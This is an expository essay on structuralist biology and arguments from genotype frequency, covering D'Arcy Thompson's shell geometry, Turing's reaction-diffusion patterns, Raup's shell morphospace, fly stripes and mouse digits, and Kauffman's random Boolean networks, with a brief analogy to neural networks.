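# Order for free, spandrels and laws of form: structuralist biology and arguments from frequency, from D'Arcy Thompson to neural networks

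## What it means to explain a form by how often it is produced

In biology, structuralism is the view that the processes that generate an organism's form explain much of that form, whatever its use. A structuralist who wants to know why a shell is a spiral looks to growth and geometry before asking what a spiral is good for. Adaptationists instead explain traits chiefly as solutions that natural selection built. The two approaches were at odds before Darwin. In the twentieth century, some structuralists began to argue from how often a form is produced. Stuart Kauffman, for instance, connected model gene networks at random, found that many of them were orderly, and concluded that some of the order in cells might arise without selection.

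Under a frequency-bias argument, we should expect an outcome because a large share of all genotypes, or of all parameter settings, produces it. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require explaining how the outcome is useful. But a large share of genotypes might produce a form that a particular organism never had a chance to produce, or produced and then lost.

### Genotypes, phenotypes and the map between them

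An organism's genotype is its hereditary make-up, in practice mostly the sequence of its DNA. Its phenotype is its traits, such as its size, shape, metabolism and how it moves. Wilhelm Johannsen drew the distinction in Denmark in 1909, and Peirson, in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*, traces it to Johannsen's experiments on heritable variation in plants. Parents pass on genotypes with occasional changes, called mutations. Natural selection occurs when individuals with some phenotypes leave more offspring than others, and fitness measures the difference. In a finite population, a variant can also spread or die out by chance, which biologists call drift. A variant has gone to fixation once every member of the population carries it.

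Mutation changes genotypes, while selection acts on phenotypes. The genotype-phenotype map connects the two by assigning to each genotype the phenotype it produces. Usually a great many genotypes produce the same phenotype. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) reviews models of such maps for folded molecules, gene circuits, metabolism and artificial creatures. Across these models, some phenotypes have vastly more genotypes than others. The fraction of all genotypes that produce a given phenotype is its phenotype frequency, which biologists began to measure in earnest only in the 1990s.

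Manrubia and colleagues point to two old lines of thought to explain why evolutionary theory went so long without this kind of explanation. Many biologists took variation to be isotropic, meaning equally available in every direction, so that only selection could give evolution a direction. Also, a fitter variant outgrows its rivals exponentially, which seemed to make differences in how often variants arise too small to matter. This second point is a good one, and any argument from frequency bias has to answer it.

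### Two ways of explaining a trait

In February 1830 the anatomists Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire and Georges Cuvier argued publicly at the Académie des Sciences in Paris. They disagreed over a memoir claiming that a vertebrate bent backward until its nape touches its anus has its organs arranged like a cephalopod's. Geoffroy welcomed the idea because he was looking for a single structural plan across the animal kingdom. Cuvier explained an animal's parts by the needs of its way of life. In *Structure and Function*, Novick traces the same disagreement from Empedocles and Aristotle to present-day developmental biology.

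Richard Owen supplied one of the best structuralist examples. A bat's wing, a dugong's front fin and a mole's forelimb are used for flying, swimming and digging, but they contain the same bones in the same arrangement. The demands of flight are therefore a poor explanation for the bones of the wing, since a limb that digs has them too. Darwin answered that the shared plan comes from a shared ancestor, and that the ancestor's plan was itself an inherited adaptation.

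Boucher (2025), in *Functionalism and structuralism in biology*, defines structuralism as the view that structure has an explanation independent of function. Boucher does so in light of Novick's objection to summing up the quarrel between structuralists and functionalists as "form explains function" against "function explains form". Novick argues that Owen cannot have meant the former, since in Owen's example one structure serves several functions. Boucher also suggests treating the quarrel as one about relative frequency, which here means counting the areas of biology in which each sort of explanation dominates, rather than counting genotypes.

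The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes three versions of the view: empirical (selection suffices to explain most traits), explanatory (adaptation is the thing most worth explaining) and methodological (looking for adaptation first is the efficient way to work). A count of genotypes bears most directly on the empirical version.

Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, gives one reason the two camps can misunderstand each other. "Why did this trait evolve?" is short for "why this trait rather than that one?", and the answer depends on which alternatives the questioner has in mind. Selection may be a complete answer if the alternatives were present in the population, but not if they were absent, because selection could not have acted on them. Alternatives may be absent because they happened not to arise or because the organism's development cannot produce them.

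### Possible, frequent, reachable, kept

Four claims about a form are easily confused. The first is that the form is possible, meaning that at least one genotype produces it. Physics and development rule out some forms, and selection cannot produce these however strong it is.

In a frequency-bias argument, a form is frequent if a large fraction of genotypes produces it. This frequency is a property of the map from genotypes to forms. It would be the same if no organism had ever had the form, and it does not by itself determine how common the form is in the wild. It also depends on how genotypes are weighted. Giving them all equal weight is a convention that would be reasonable if all mutations were equally likely, but they are not. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023) note in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* that DNA in a wide range of species mutates with a bias toward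 substitutions that exchange A with G or C with T.

Whether a form is easily reached depends on the genotypes that living individuals carry, because evolution starts from these and changes them a little at a time. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied this in RNA, a chain molecule that folds back on itself, with the sequence as genotype and the fold as phenotype. Sequences of 20 letters give 11,219 different folds. Schaper and Louis took one of the most common folds and examined a connected set of some 460 million sequences that produce it. Single mutations from this set led to just over three quarters of all folds. The 2,580 folds that these mutations did not reach included some that each account for a large share of all sequences of this length.

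A form can also be explained by its history. Bats and moles have the same forelimb bones because both inherited them from a common ancestor, and this explanation doesn't require an estimate of what fraction of conceivable limbs have those bones.

Finally, selection may keep a form once it has appeared. Whether it does depends on the form's fitness and on population size, since a new mutant starts as a single copy and can die out by chance even when it is beneficial.

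A frequent form must be possible, but a given organism may be unable to reach it, even when a rare form is a single mutation away. Selection may also discard either form. Each claim about a form needs its own evidence. A single specimen shows that a form is possible, but showing that it is frequent takes a count or a large random sample of genotypes. Showing that it is reachable requires mutating the actual organism or a faithful model of it, and showing that selection would keep it requires measuring fitness.

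### An example with ten bits

Manrubia and colleagues describe a family of simple maps in which some positions of a sequence determine the phenotype and the rest can vary without effect. For example, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible genotypes of 10 bits. Phenotype A requires 1s in the first three positions, and the other seven can vary, so 2^7 = 128 genotypes produce it. Phenotype B requires the pattern 100000000 in the first nine positions, and only the last can vary, so 2 genotypes produce it. In this example, the remaining 894 all produce an ancestral phenotype, O.

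In random draws of genomes, A turns up on average once in 8 draws and B once in 512. A is 64 (2^6) times as frequent because B constrains six more positions, each of which halves its frequency. Nothing in the example so far makes A better than B at anything.

A population that starts at O can reach A or B by mutation. Each genotype has ten neighbours one bit away, so the 894 O genotypes have 8,940 possible mutations. Of these, 384 lead to A and 18 lead to B, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Three in ten mutations destroy A, while nine in ten destroy B. A population drifting without selection therefore enters A about 21 times as often as B and stays three times as long on each visit. In the long run it spends 64 times as long in A as in B, which matches the ratio of their genotypes.

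Those are averages, but a real population starts from particular genotypes. From 0111111110, one mutation gives A, while B is nine mutations away. From 1100000000, one mutation gives A and another gives B, so the next mutation is no more likely to produce A than B, even though 128 genotypes produce A and only two produce B.

Suppose a population has 10,000 members, each with one set of genes, and the environment changes so that A is 0.1 percent fitter than O. How fit must B be to draw level with A?

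The old argument from exponential growth is right when A and B are both already numerous. B then needs only a slight advantage over A to spread. An advantage well above 1 in 10,000 outweighs drift, regardless of how many genotypes produce each phenotype.

The result is different if each variant has to arise by new mutation, and mutations are so rare that the population usually carries one genotype at a time. Cano and colleagues write the rate of change to a new variant as Nμπ. Population size N times mutation rate μ is the number of new mutants per generation, and π is the probability that any one of them becomes fixed. The odds between two variants are then the ratio of their mutation rates times the ratio of their fixation probabilities. Averaged over the O genotypes, mutation produces A 21 times as often as B, so B needs 21 times A's chance of fixation to be equally likely. In a large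 population, π is about 1 − e^(−2s) for a variant with advantage s, or roughly 2s when s is small. This gives A a 0.2 percent chance of fixation. B needs a 4.3 percent chance, which requires an advantage over O of about 2.2 percent, some 22 times A's. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, no advantage could have made B as likely as A if A had been more than about 2.4 percent fitter than O.

If the population starts at 0111111110, A will very probably fix before B first appears. B's fitness then doesn't matter, because the way from A to B leads back through O, which is now the less fit phenotype. A single O mutant in a population of A takes over with a probability of about 4 in a trillion.

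Over a long enough time, the fitness advantage B needs shrinks again. When mutations are rare and the population has had time to wander over the whole map, Manrubia and colleagues give the probability of finding it at a phenotype as proportional to Ω × e^(2NF). Ω is the number of genotypes for the phenotype, F is its fitness on a logarithmic scale, and N is the effective population size, which governs drift. A and B are equally likely when 2N times their difference in fitness equals ln 64, or about 4.16. For N = 10,000, B needs an advantage of 0.02 percent, a hundredth of what it needed when it had to arrive by mutation in competition with A. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* (Khatri and Goldstein, 2015) derives the same balance for organisms with two sets of genes, where a 4 replaces the 2 and the necessary advantage halves. The formula is sound on its assumptions,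 but it describes a population that has left A and returned many times, which is unlikely when the chance is 4 in a trillion.

So even with the same map and the same two phenotypes, the advantage B needs ranges from almost none to more than any fitness could provide, depending on whether and when B appears.

Rare forms arrive late in RNA simulations as well as in toy genomes. Schaper and Louis found that the median wait for a new RNA fold is inversely proportional to the share of mutations that lead to it. The most common folds appeared within about 1,000 generations, but after 2 billion generations more than 42 percent of the folds one mutation away from the starting set had still not appeared. In another simulation, two folds were both fitter than the starting one, and mutation produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The fold that mutation produced more often usually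 took over, even when the rarer one was much fitter.

Experiments on bacteria add some support to the computational results. Cano and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Maclean and colleagues let 284 cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolve resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. Known mutation rates differed 30-fold among the resistance mutations, while estimated fixation probabilities differed only about twofold across the resistant variants. The two most common outcomes had middling fitness. Horton and colleagues altered the DNA of a *Pseudomonas fluorescens* strain that took the same mutational route in over 95 percent of cases. When they removed a mutation-prone spot without changing the protein, the strain stopped relying on that route. Building the spot into another strain had the opposite effect.

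These experiments show that supply can steer adaptation, but not that phenotype frequency sets the supply, because the difference lay in how readily particular DNA letters mutate, and the experiments did not count genotypes. Supply also does not always matter. In simulations that Cano and colleagues describe, mutation bias has its full effect when Nμ is around 0.0001, loses most of that effect between 0.01 and 1, and has none when mutants are plentiful enough.

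### The neural-network counterpart

The same vocabulary can be applied to neural networks. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to the genotype, and the function that the network computes with them corresponds to the phenotype. The probability P(f) that randomly drawn weights compute a function f then corresponds to phenotype frequency. This analogy has to be tested. Manrubia and colleagues discuss work that draws a similar one for programmable electronic circuits, where the circuit's configuration is the genotype, the function it computes is the phenotype, and some functions have far more configurations than others. But a trained network differs from such a circuit. Its weights vary continuously, so a "share" of them is undefined until someone chooses a distribution to draw them from. Training also usually moves the weights step by step in a direction that reduces error,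 whereas evolution depends on random mutations. A function with a large P(f) might be far from the path that training takes, much as some common RNA folds can't be reached by a single mutation.

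## Laws of form: physics and geometry as causes of shape, from 1917

In *On Growth and Form* (1917), the Scottish biologist D'Arcy Wentworth Thompson argued from physics about the shapes of living things, because nobody could count genotypes at the time. He called the form of any object a "diagram of forces", meaning that we can work back from its shape to the forces that act on it now or that acted on it as it formed. This should hold for a shell or a leaf as much as for a sandy bay.

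Thompson did not deny that selection sifts the better from the worse, but he complained that biologists who found "survival of the fittest" a satisfying answer stopped looking for physical causes. He borrowed Aristotle's example of a house, which is there for people to live in but also because builders laid one stone on another.

*On Growth and Form* makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that no organism breaks the laws of physics, which is true of every form, including any that selection assembled piece by piece. The strong claim is that physical forces directly produce many particular forms, which has to be judged case by case.

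### Soap films, spiral shells and a tilted fish

The energy of a liquid surface is proportional to its area, so a free drop settles into a sphere, which has the smallest surface for its volume. Where three soap films of equal tension meet along an edge, their pulls balance only if the films are 120 degrees apart. Thompson compared the walls between cells in frogs' eggs, algae and plant tissue with the partitions between bubbles. If cell surfaces behave like films, an organism needs no inherited instruction for the 120-degree angle. When cells of similar size and surface tension are packed in a sheet, they press one another into rough hexagons.

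A hexagonal shape does not prove that tension or pressure made it. Thompson classed the honeycomb with froth. He followed Erasmus Bartholin, who had proposed in the seventeenth century that each bee tries to make its circle as large as possible, and that equal pressures turn the circles into hexagons. Ball (2013), in *Hits, Misses and Close Calls*, counts this as a mistake, because bees measure the angles and wall thicknesses of their cells.

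The argument about shells is stronger. A snail adds to its shell only at the mouth. Suppose that the shell keeps the same shape as it grows. A turn through any given angle must then enlarge it by the same factor at every age. If r is the distance from the centre of the spiral at angle θ, this means that dr/dθ = γr, where γ is a constant growth rate. The solution is

r = a·e^(γθ),

where a is the distance at θ = 0. This curve is the logarithmic spiral. One full turn multiplies r by e^(2πγ), and the curve crosses every line from the centre at the same angle α, with γ = cot α. So the animal needs no plan of a spiral, only growth that stays in proportion.

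Henry Moseley had applied this curve to shells by 1838. *Lead and slant on the geometry of coiling in gastropods* (Filin 2026) gives 0.2 as a typical upper limit for γ in snails, so each whorl is typically at most about 3.5 times as large as the one before. A snail's spiral usually winds around a cone, and different lines along the shell climb at different angles, but they must all share one value of γ. Otherwise one part of the shell would outgrow the rest and the shape would change.

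Filin also shows how geometry can account for a pattern that looks like adaptation. Snail shells with wider cones tend to expand faster, and researchers have tried to explain this by strength, stability or economy of material. But when the expansion rate γ is small, geometry requires that tan λ × tan β ≈ γ, where β is half the angle at the cone's tip and λ is the slope at which the coil descends. If tan λ stays at 0.2, a shell with γ = 0.05 has a β of 14 degrees, and one with γ = 0.1 has a β of 27 degrees. Faster expansion at the same slope therefore gives a wider cone without any selection on the cone. Selection may still act on the slope, because the whorls of a shell with a round mouth touch only if λ is below about 18 degrees.

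Real shells fit the ideal model only roughly. Collins, Klapaukh and colleagues (2021), in *Going round the twist*, measured 176 fossil and modern shells from 25 snail species. The model's assumptions, that shells grow exponentially without changing shape and that the outside follows the inside, failed in all 25 species. Proportional growth is still a good explanation of why shells are spirals, but it is an approximation, not a law.

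In his last chapter Thompson compared whole animals. He drew the fish *Argyropelecus olfersi* on a square grid, then redrew it on a grid whose axes stood 70 degrees apart. The result is a good likeness of *Sternoptyx diaphana*, a fish of another genus. The tilt moves a point at (x, y) to (x + 0.34y, 0.94y), so one angle describes differences all over the body. A coordinated change in growth is a more plausible explanation than selection adjusting the snout, belly and tail separately, because separate adjustments would be unlikely to all fit one tilt. But the grid does not show what that change was, and selection could have favoured it for any one of its effects.

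Thompson said little about how organisms inherit the growth rates and tensions that his explanations required. He also didn't explain animal markings. As Ball notes, he conceded after a thousand pages of the 1942 edition that pattern had been "wellnigh left out", and he described how a zebra's stripes follow its body but not what produces them. Yet the same edition contains a good clue in its account of a thin layer of liquid heated evenly from below, which breaks up into hexagonal currents of a definite size. The uniform layer is unstable, so a slight excess of heat anywhere is enough to start the motion.

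### Turing's two substances

Ten years later, the mathematician Alan Turing worked out a chemical counterpart in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952). He asked how an embryo that starts as a sphere could become a horse if chemical reactions and diffusion preserve perfect symmetry. He answered that no real embryo is perfectly symmetrical, and that small irregularities grow in an unstable system.

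Turing illustrated this with two neighbouring cells that contain two substances, X and Y. Reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so X promotes both substances and Y suppresses both. Each substance also diffuses from the cell where it is more concentrated to the other. When the concentrations differ by 1, X crosses at the rate 0.5 and Y at 4.5, nine times as fast.

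If all four concentrations are 1, nothing changes. Suppose instead that the first cell has X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the second has X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98. In the first cell, reactions add X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22, while diffusion removes X at 0.06 and Y at 0.18. The first cell therefore gains X at 0.12 and Y at 0.04, and the second loses them at the same rates. Each gain is twice that substance's excess over 1, so the difference between the cells grows exponentially.

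Unequal diffusion is essential in this example. A cell alone returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, because the surplus Y suppresses the surplus X. If X and Y diffused equally fast, the two cells would even out even sooner. But since Y diffuses much faster, it leaves the first cell before it can suppress X there and suppresses X in the second cell instead.

In a larger tissue, this instability also picks out a spacing. Any small disturbance is a sum of waves of different lengths, and each wave grows or shrinks at a rate p given by

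(p − a + μU)(p − d + νU) = bc.

Here μ and ν are the diffusion rates of X and Y, and U is (2π/wavelength)². The coefficients a, b, c and d are the effects of small excesses of X and Y on production, and in the example they are 5, −6, 6 and −7. Very long waves die away because neighbouring cells are so alike that each behaves as if it were alone. Very short waves die away because diffusion flattens even X. If the two-cell reactions took place in continuous tissue with the same diffusion rates, waves between about 2.2 and 27 units long would grow, and a wave of about 4.4 units would grow fastest. The reaction and diffusion rates determine the distance between peaks, but chance determines where the first one falls because nothing in the tissue marks a place for it.

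Turing used the Manchester University computer to simulate a ring of 20 cells with more elaborate reactions. The ring had room for 3.3 preferred wavelengths, so three peaks usually formed. If the system became unstable slowly, four peaks were not a serious possibility. If it became unstable quickly, four sometimes formed, though Turing did not know how often. This is an early example of a generator that produces some forms more often than others, with odds that depended on how quickly the system became unstable as well as on the reactions.

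Turing had little biological evidence. He suggested that such waves place the five to ten tentacles of *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, and the whorls of five to nine leaves on the plant woodruff. In both, the number should be roughly the circumference of the growing ring divided by the wavelength. But the reactions were imaginary, as he acknowledged. Chemists later obtained such patterns in lifeless mixtures, and in the 1970s and 1980s, Ball recounts, James Murray and Hans Meinhardt showed that the mechanism could generate zebra stripes, leopard spots and the markings on mollusc shells. Their models did not establish that the animals actually use this mechanism.

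### Raup's space of possible shells

The American palaeontologist David Raup extended Thompson's work on the spiral to shells that do not exist. *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems* (Raup, 1966) describes a coiled shell with four numbers. W is the factor by which the spiral expands in one turn (e^(2πγ) in the earlier notation). D measures how far the shell's tube lies from the axis, T measures how quickly the tube moves along the axis, and S describes the shape of its cross-section. According to *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form*, Raup drew the possible shells with an analog computer and an oscilloscope, on the assumption that every combination of the four numbers is possible.

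If W, D and T are the axes of a cube, each point in the cube represents a shell. In his 1980 essay *The Evolutionary Biology of Constraint*, Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist and critic of adaptationism, observed that changing these three numbers can turn a snail into a clam, an ammonite or a brachiopod, and that living forms fill rather little of the cube. An adaptationist can say that the missing shells would work badly, while a structuralist can say that development doesn't produce them. It is also possible that evolution hasn't reached them yet.

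For some empty regions the first answer is clearly right. Suppose a shell coils in a plane, with the outer edge of its tube at distance 1 from the axis and the inner edge at distance D. One turn later the inner edge is at distance WD, so the new whorl overlaps the old one if WD is less than 1. Raup pointed out that a shell in two halves cannot have a working hinge if its whorls overlap, which excludes clams and brachiopods from part of the cube. Snails and ammonites have no hinge, and many of their shells fall in that part.

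Other gaps are harder to explain. Ward, in *Comparative shell shape distributions in Jurassic-Cretaceous ammonites and Jurassic-Tertiary nautilids*, plotted the shell shapes of 988 species of ammonites and 205 of nautilids, two groups of swimming molluscs with chambered shells. The two groups occupied largely separate areas of the plot. A region with no ammonites may therefore contain nautilids, in which case neither physics nor the demands of swimming can fully explain the gap. Perhaps ammonite development could not produce those shells, or perhaps nautilids kept ammonites out, and the plot is compatible with either explanation.

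Crowded regions raise the same difficulty. Of 597 genera of early ammonoids (the group that includes ammonites), 239 shared one combination of expansion, overlap and cross-section. Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002), in *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*, report that Raup saw no sign of selection for any single function but thought the favoured region minimised several problems at once. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* likewise treats ammonoid shapes as compromises between tasks. These explanations are reasonable, but ammonoid mutations may instead have produced such shells unusually often. To test that, we would need to know what those mutations did, which we cannot learn from fossils.

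The amount of empty space is also a poor measure of constraint, because it depends on how the axes are scaled. Suppose the axis for W runs from 1 to a million. Values below 3.5, which cover most snails, take up 0.00025 percent of an evenly spaced axis but 9 percent of a logarithmic one. Neither figure is the share of genotypes that produce those shells. Raup's cube shows which shells are geometrically possible but does not include phenotype frequencies.

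### Seven stripes and five fingers

In living embryos, experimenters can take apart the mechanism that produces a pattern. Early in the development of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the gene *even-skipped* becomes active in seven regular stripes across the embryo, a pattern that looks very much like one of Turing's standing waves. In 1978 Stuart Kauffman, better known for his work on random gene networks, and colleagues modelled the fly's compartments, which are blocks of cells whose descendants do not mix, as products of such waves. This was a sensible guess because one set of reactions would have accounted for the whole series of boundaries.

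The fly turned out to place its stripes by a much clumsier method, in which nothing corresponds to a wavelength. *Even-skipped* has several separate enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch a gene on when the right proteins bind to them. One enhancer drives stripe 2, another stripes 3 and 7, and another stripes 4 and 6. *Transcriptional enhancers and their communication with gene promoters* explains how the stripe 2 enhancer works. Two proteins in the front part of the embryo, Bicoid and Hunchback, activate it. Two others, Giant and Krüppel, repress it on either side of the stripe. Only a band two or three cells wide has the activators without the repressors.

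A single process can space all seven stripes, and so can a collection of switches that evolution adjusted one at a time, so a simple-looking pattern does not prove that a simple mechanism produced it. The switches can also vary a good deal. *Sepsid even-skipped Enhancers Are Functionally Conserved in Drosophila* reports that enhancers from sepsids, a distantly related family of flies, drove very similar stripes in *Drosophila* embryos, even though their DNA sequences differed extensively.

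More recent work assigns a larger role to the network as a whole. Pair-rule genes such as *even-skipped* also have enhancers that respond to the pair-rule genes themselves and drive all seven stripes together. *Compensatory action of different types of cis-regulatory elements buffers the striped expression* (Fischer, Au and colleagues, 2025) reports that in flies without the stripe 2 enhancer of *even-skipped*, the stripe was abnormal at first but then recovered, and the flies were viable and fertile. *Dynamic patterning by the Drosophila pair-rule network reconciles long-germ and short-germ segmentation*, which combines simulations with experimental data, likewise concludes that the pattern requires both the network's own dynamics and position signals from outside it.

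This mixture may have a historical explanation. The beetle *Tribolium* forms its segments in sequence, using pair-rule genes that oscillate. *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades* suggests that the fly's seven-stripe enhancers may descend from parts of such a clock. If so, the fly inherited a periodic generator and added separate switches to it. This does not make the standing-wave explanation correct, but it does mean that "one switch per stripe" is also too simple.

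Fingers are a better case for Turing. Future digits first appear as stripes of activity in *Sox9*, a gene that marks developing cartilage, and limb cells grown in a dish also form repeating *Sox9* patterns. *Wnt/β-catenin Signaling in Tissue Self-Organization* credits Raspopovic and colleagues with identifying a reaction-diffusion system in mouse digits by combining mathematical models with experiments. The system consists of *Sox9* and two kinds of signalling protein, BMP and WNT. According to *Making and shaping endochondral and intramembranous bones*, BMP signalling enlarges the cartilage of the digits and WNT signalling reduces it. The model produces five digits as the limb grows. Changing its parameters produces extra digits, forked digits and detached pieces of skeleton, all of which occur in abnormal limbs.

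The most persuasive evidence comes from changes to the spacing. When researchers removed almost all the distal *Hox* genes, which are active towards the end of the limb, mice formed up to 14 narrower digits. Expanding the tissue that forms the hand also increases the number of digits. We would expect both results if digit number depends on the width of the hand divided by a wavelength. If each digit had its own switch, losing a few genes would be more likely to delete or deform particular digits than to fit many thin ones into the same hand.

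The same three components also appear in fish. Onimaru et al. (2016), in *The fin-to-limb transition as the re-organization of a Turing pattern*, found spots of *Sox9* activity in the fins of catshark embryos, with BMP and WNT out of phase with the spots, much as a model of a related network would predict.

The case is weaker for the joints within each finger. *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation* cites an experiment in which a foil barrier inserted into a growing digit altered the proportions of its bones. This suggests that something must diffuse along the digit, but a barrier would also disrupt a simple gradient from one end. Regular spacing can also have mechanical causes. *Tracheal Ring Formation*, on the cartilage rings of the windpipe, notes that many chemical and mechanical instabilities can produce such patterns.

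Even in the hand, the mechanism explains only some features. It accounts for the regular spacing of the digits and the kinds of abnormal hand that occur, but not for why a mouse has five digits rather than six. A somewhat wider hand or a shorter wavelength would give six, so something must keep both within the range that gives five, and it may well be selection.

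## Random Boolean networks and Kauffman's "order for free", 1969 to 1995

Thompson and Turing each proposed particular mechanisms for particular forms, and Stuart Kauffman did the same with standing waves in the fly embryo. In his bolder and best-known work, Kauffman started from networks of genes whose wiring nobody knew and drew conclusions from what most such networks have in common.

In 1961 and 1963 François Jacob and Jacques Monod reported that genes in the bacterium *E. coli* switch one another on and off. This suggested how one body can contain cells as different as liver and nerve cells, which carry the same genes but have different ones switched on. Kauffman (1991), in *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, recalls wondering as a medical student whether the order of a developing embryo could arise by itself in such a network. The usual view was that selection had built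 the order one useful connection at a time. Kauffman guessed that even genes connected at random would behave in an orderly way, as long as only a few others controlled each one.

### Nodes, rules and attractors

Kauffman published the model now known as a random Boolean network in *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969). Its N nodes stand for genes, and each is either on (1) or off (0). Each node takes inputs from K nodes drawn at random and has a rule, also drawn at random, that gives its next state for every combination of its inputs' current states. K inputs have 2^K combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^(2^K) possible rules. That makes 4 rules for one input, 16 for two and 256 for three. All the nodes update at the same time. The wiring and the rules stay fixed once they are drawn, so nothing after the start is random.

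Drossel (2007), in *Random Boolean Networks*, sorts the 16 two-input rules by how they respond to their inputs. Two are constant. Four copy or invert one input and ignore the other. Eight give the same output for three of the four input combinations, as AND and OR do. The last two, "exactly one input is on" and its opposite, "both inputs are in the same state", change their output whenever either input changes alone.

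A network of three nodes is small enough to run by hand. Suppose A copies B, B comes on if A or C was on, and C comes on if A and B were in the same state. The eight possible states then lead to one another as follows.

| State now (ABC) | Next state | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 111 |
| 001 | 011 | 111 |
| 010 | 100 | alternates between 010 and 100 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 |
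| 100 | 010 | alternates between 010 and 100 |
| 101 | 010 | alternates between 010 and 100 |
| 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each of the eight states has exactly one successor, so the network must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. The repeating part is called an attractor. This network has two attractors, the single state 111 and the alternating pair 010 and 100. The basin of attraction of 111 contains five states, since 000 leads to 001, then 011, then 110 and finally 111. The other three states are in the basin of the alternating pair.

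The state 111 is more stable than the alternating pair. If we switch off A or C while the network rests at 111, it returns to 111. If we switch off B, it goes to the alternating pair and stays there. There are six ways to flip one node while the network is in the pair, and five of them lead to 111.

Nobody can draw up this table for a large network. One with 100,000 nodes has 2^100,000 states, a number of more than 30,000 digits.

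Kauffman's networks receive no signals from the environment. Jacob and Monod's best-known circuit, by contrast, responds to food, producing the enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and no better food is. In the 1969 paper, Kauffman argues that we have to understand an undisturbed network before we can understand a disturbed one, and that a sea urchin develops in an orderly way in nearly uniform surroundings. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks*, doubts that Kauffman meant this only as a first step, because Kauffman's later work also stressed internal dynamics and neglected adaptation. Leaving out the environment is reasonable for studying what networks do by themselves. But without an environment, no behaviour of a network can be more useful than another, so the model alone cannot show how selection and spontaneous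 order would interact.

### Why two inputs give order

In *Order for Free*, a chapter of John Brockman's collection *The Third Culture* (1995), Kauffman describes 10,000 light bulbs, each wired at random to two others and given a random switching rule. He writes that most people, including outstanding physicists, expect the bulbs to flicker chaotically.

If every node in a random Boolean network of N nodes takes input from every other node, each state in effect has a random successor. The network then typically runs through about 2^(N/2) states before it repeats. With 200 nodes, that is about 10^30 steps, which at a million steps a second would take about two million times the age of the universe. Kauffman's simulations of networks with two inputs per node gave short cycles instead, and most small disturbances died out.

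He traced this to a class of rules he called canalizing, in which one state of one input settles the output. OR is canalizing because a single "on" input turns the output on. Of the 16 two-input rules, 14 are canalizing if we count the constant ones. With three inputs the figure is 120 of 256, and with four it is 3,514 of 65,536, or about 5 percent. If a node's canalizing input is stuck in the state that settles its output, the node is stuck too, and it may in turn fix the nodes it controls. Kauffman found that in an orderly network the stuck nodes form a connected region that spans the network. The nodes that still change are confined to islands within that region, and the islands cannot influence one another.

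In *Behavior of Gene Nets*, Kauffman adds that virtually all known regulated genes follow canalizing rules when treated as on/off switches. This supports the model, but it raises the question of why real genes follow such rules.

### The boundary between order and chaos

For years the evidence for order at K = 2 came mostly from simulations. Then, in *Random Networks of Automata*, the physicists Derrida and Pomeau (1986) found a simple way to calculate where order ends.

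Two networks with identical wiring and rules start in different states, and d is the fraction of nodes that differ between them. We want to know what fraction will differ one step later.

Consider one node. The probability that all K of its inputs agree in the two copies is (1 − d)^K. If they do, the node's next state is the same in both. Otherwise, with probability 1 − (1 − d)^K, the two copies look up different entries in the node's rule. Let p be the chance that any given entry is a 1. Two different entries then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either the first is 1 and the second 0 or the other way round. The next fraction is therefore

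d′ = 2p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − d)^K].

This is correct for the first step in a large network with randomly chosen starting states. Later steps are more difficult to analyze because the wiring and rules that determine the next step also affected which nodes now differ. Derrida and Pomeau avoided this difficulty by drawing new wiring and new rules at every step. They called this the annealed model, as opposed to Kauffman's quenched model, in which both stay fixed. Genomes do not rewire themselves at every step, and Kauffman writes that no biologist would have dared to suppose that they do.

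Redrawing the rules between steps makes no difference as long as no rule is used twice. A node's state depends on K nodes one step earlier, on up to K² nodes two steps earlier, and so on. If all of these nodes are different, each rule is used only once. In a very large random network with few inputs per node, it takes many steps before the same node is likely to appear twice. Drossel notes that physicists generally believe the annealed results also hold for fixed networks in the limit of infinite size.

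When d is small, 1 − (1 − d)^K is close to Kd, and the formula becomes

d′ ≈ 2p(1 − p)K × d.

The factor in front of d is the slope of the map at d = 0. A small disturbance shrinks at every step if this slope is below 1 (the ordered regime) and grows if it is above 1 (the chaotic regime). The boundary is at K = 1/[2p(1 − p)], which gives K = 2 for unbiased rules, where p = 1/2.

With K = 2 and unbiased rules, the map is d′ = d − d²/2. If 1 percent of the nodes differ at first, 0.995 percent differ after one step, and the difference takes about 200 steps to halve. Networks with two inputs per node are therefore critical, meaning they lie on the boundary, although Kauffman often described them as ordered.

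With K = 3 the slope is 1.5, so a difference of 1 percent grows to 1.5 percent after one step and 2.2 percent after two. After ten steps about a quarter of the nodes differ. Growth stops where d′ = d, which gives d² − 3d + 1 = 0. The relevant solution is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, so any two starting states that differ in more than a negligible fraction of nodes should end up differing in about 38 percent of them. This calculation contradicts, for three inputs and unbiased rules, Kauffman's claim in the abstract of his 1969 paper that nets of genes with two or three inputs show "great order and stability".

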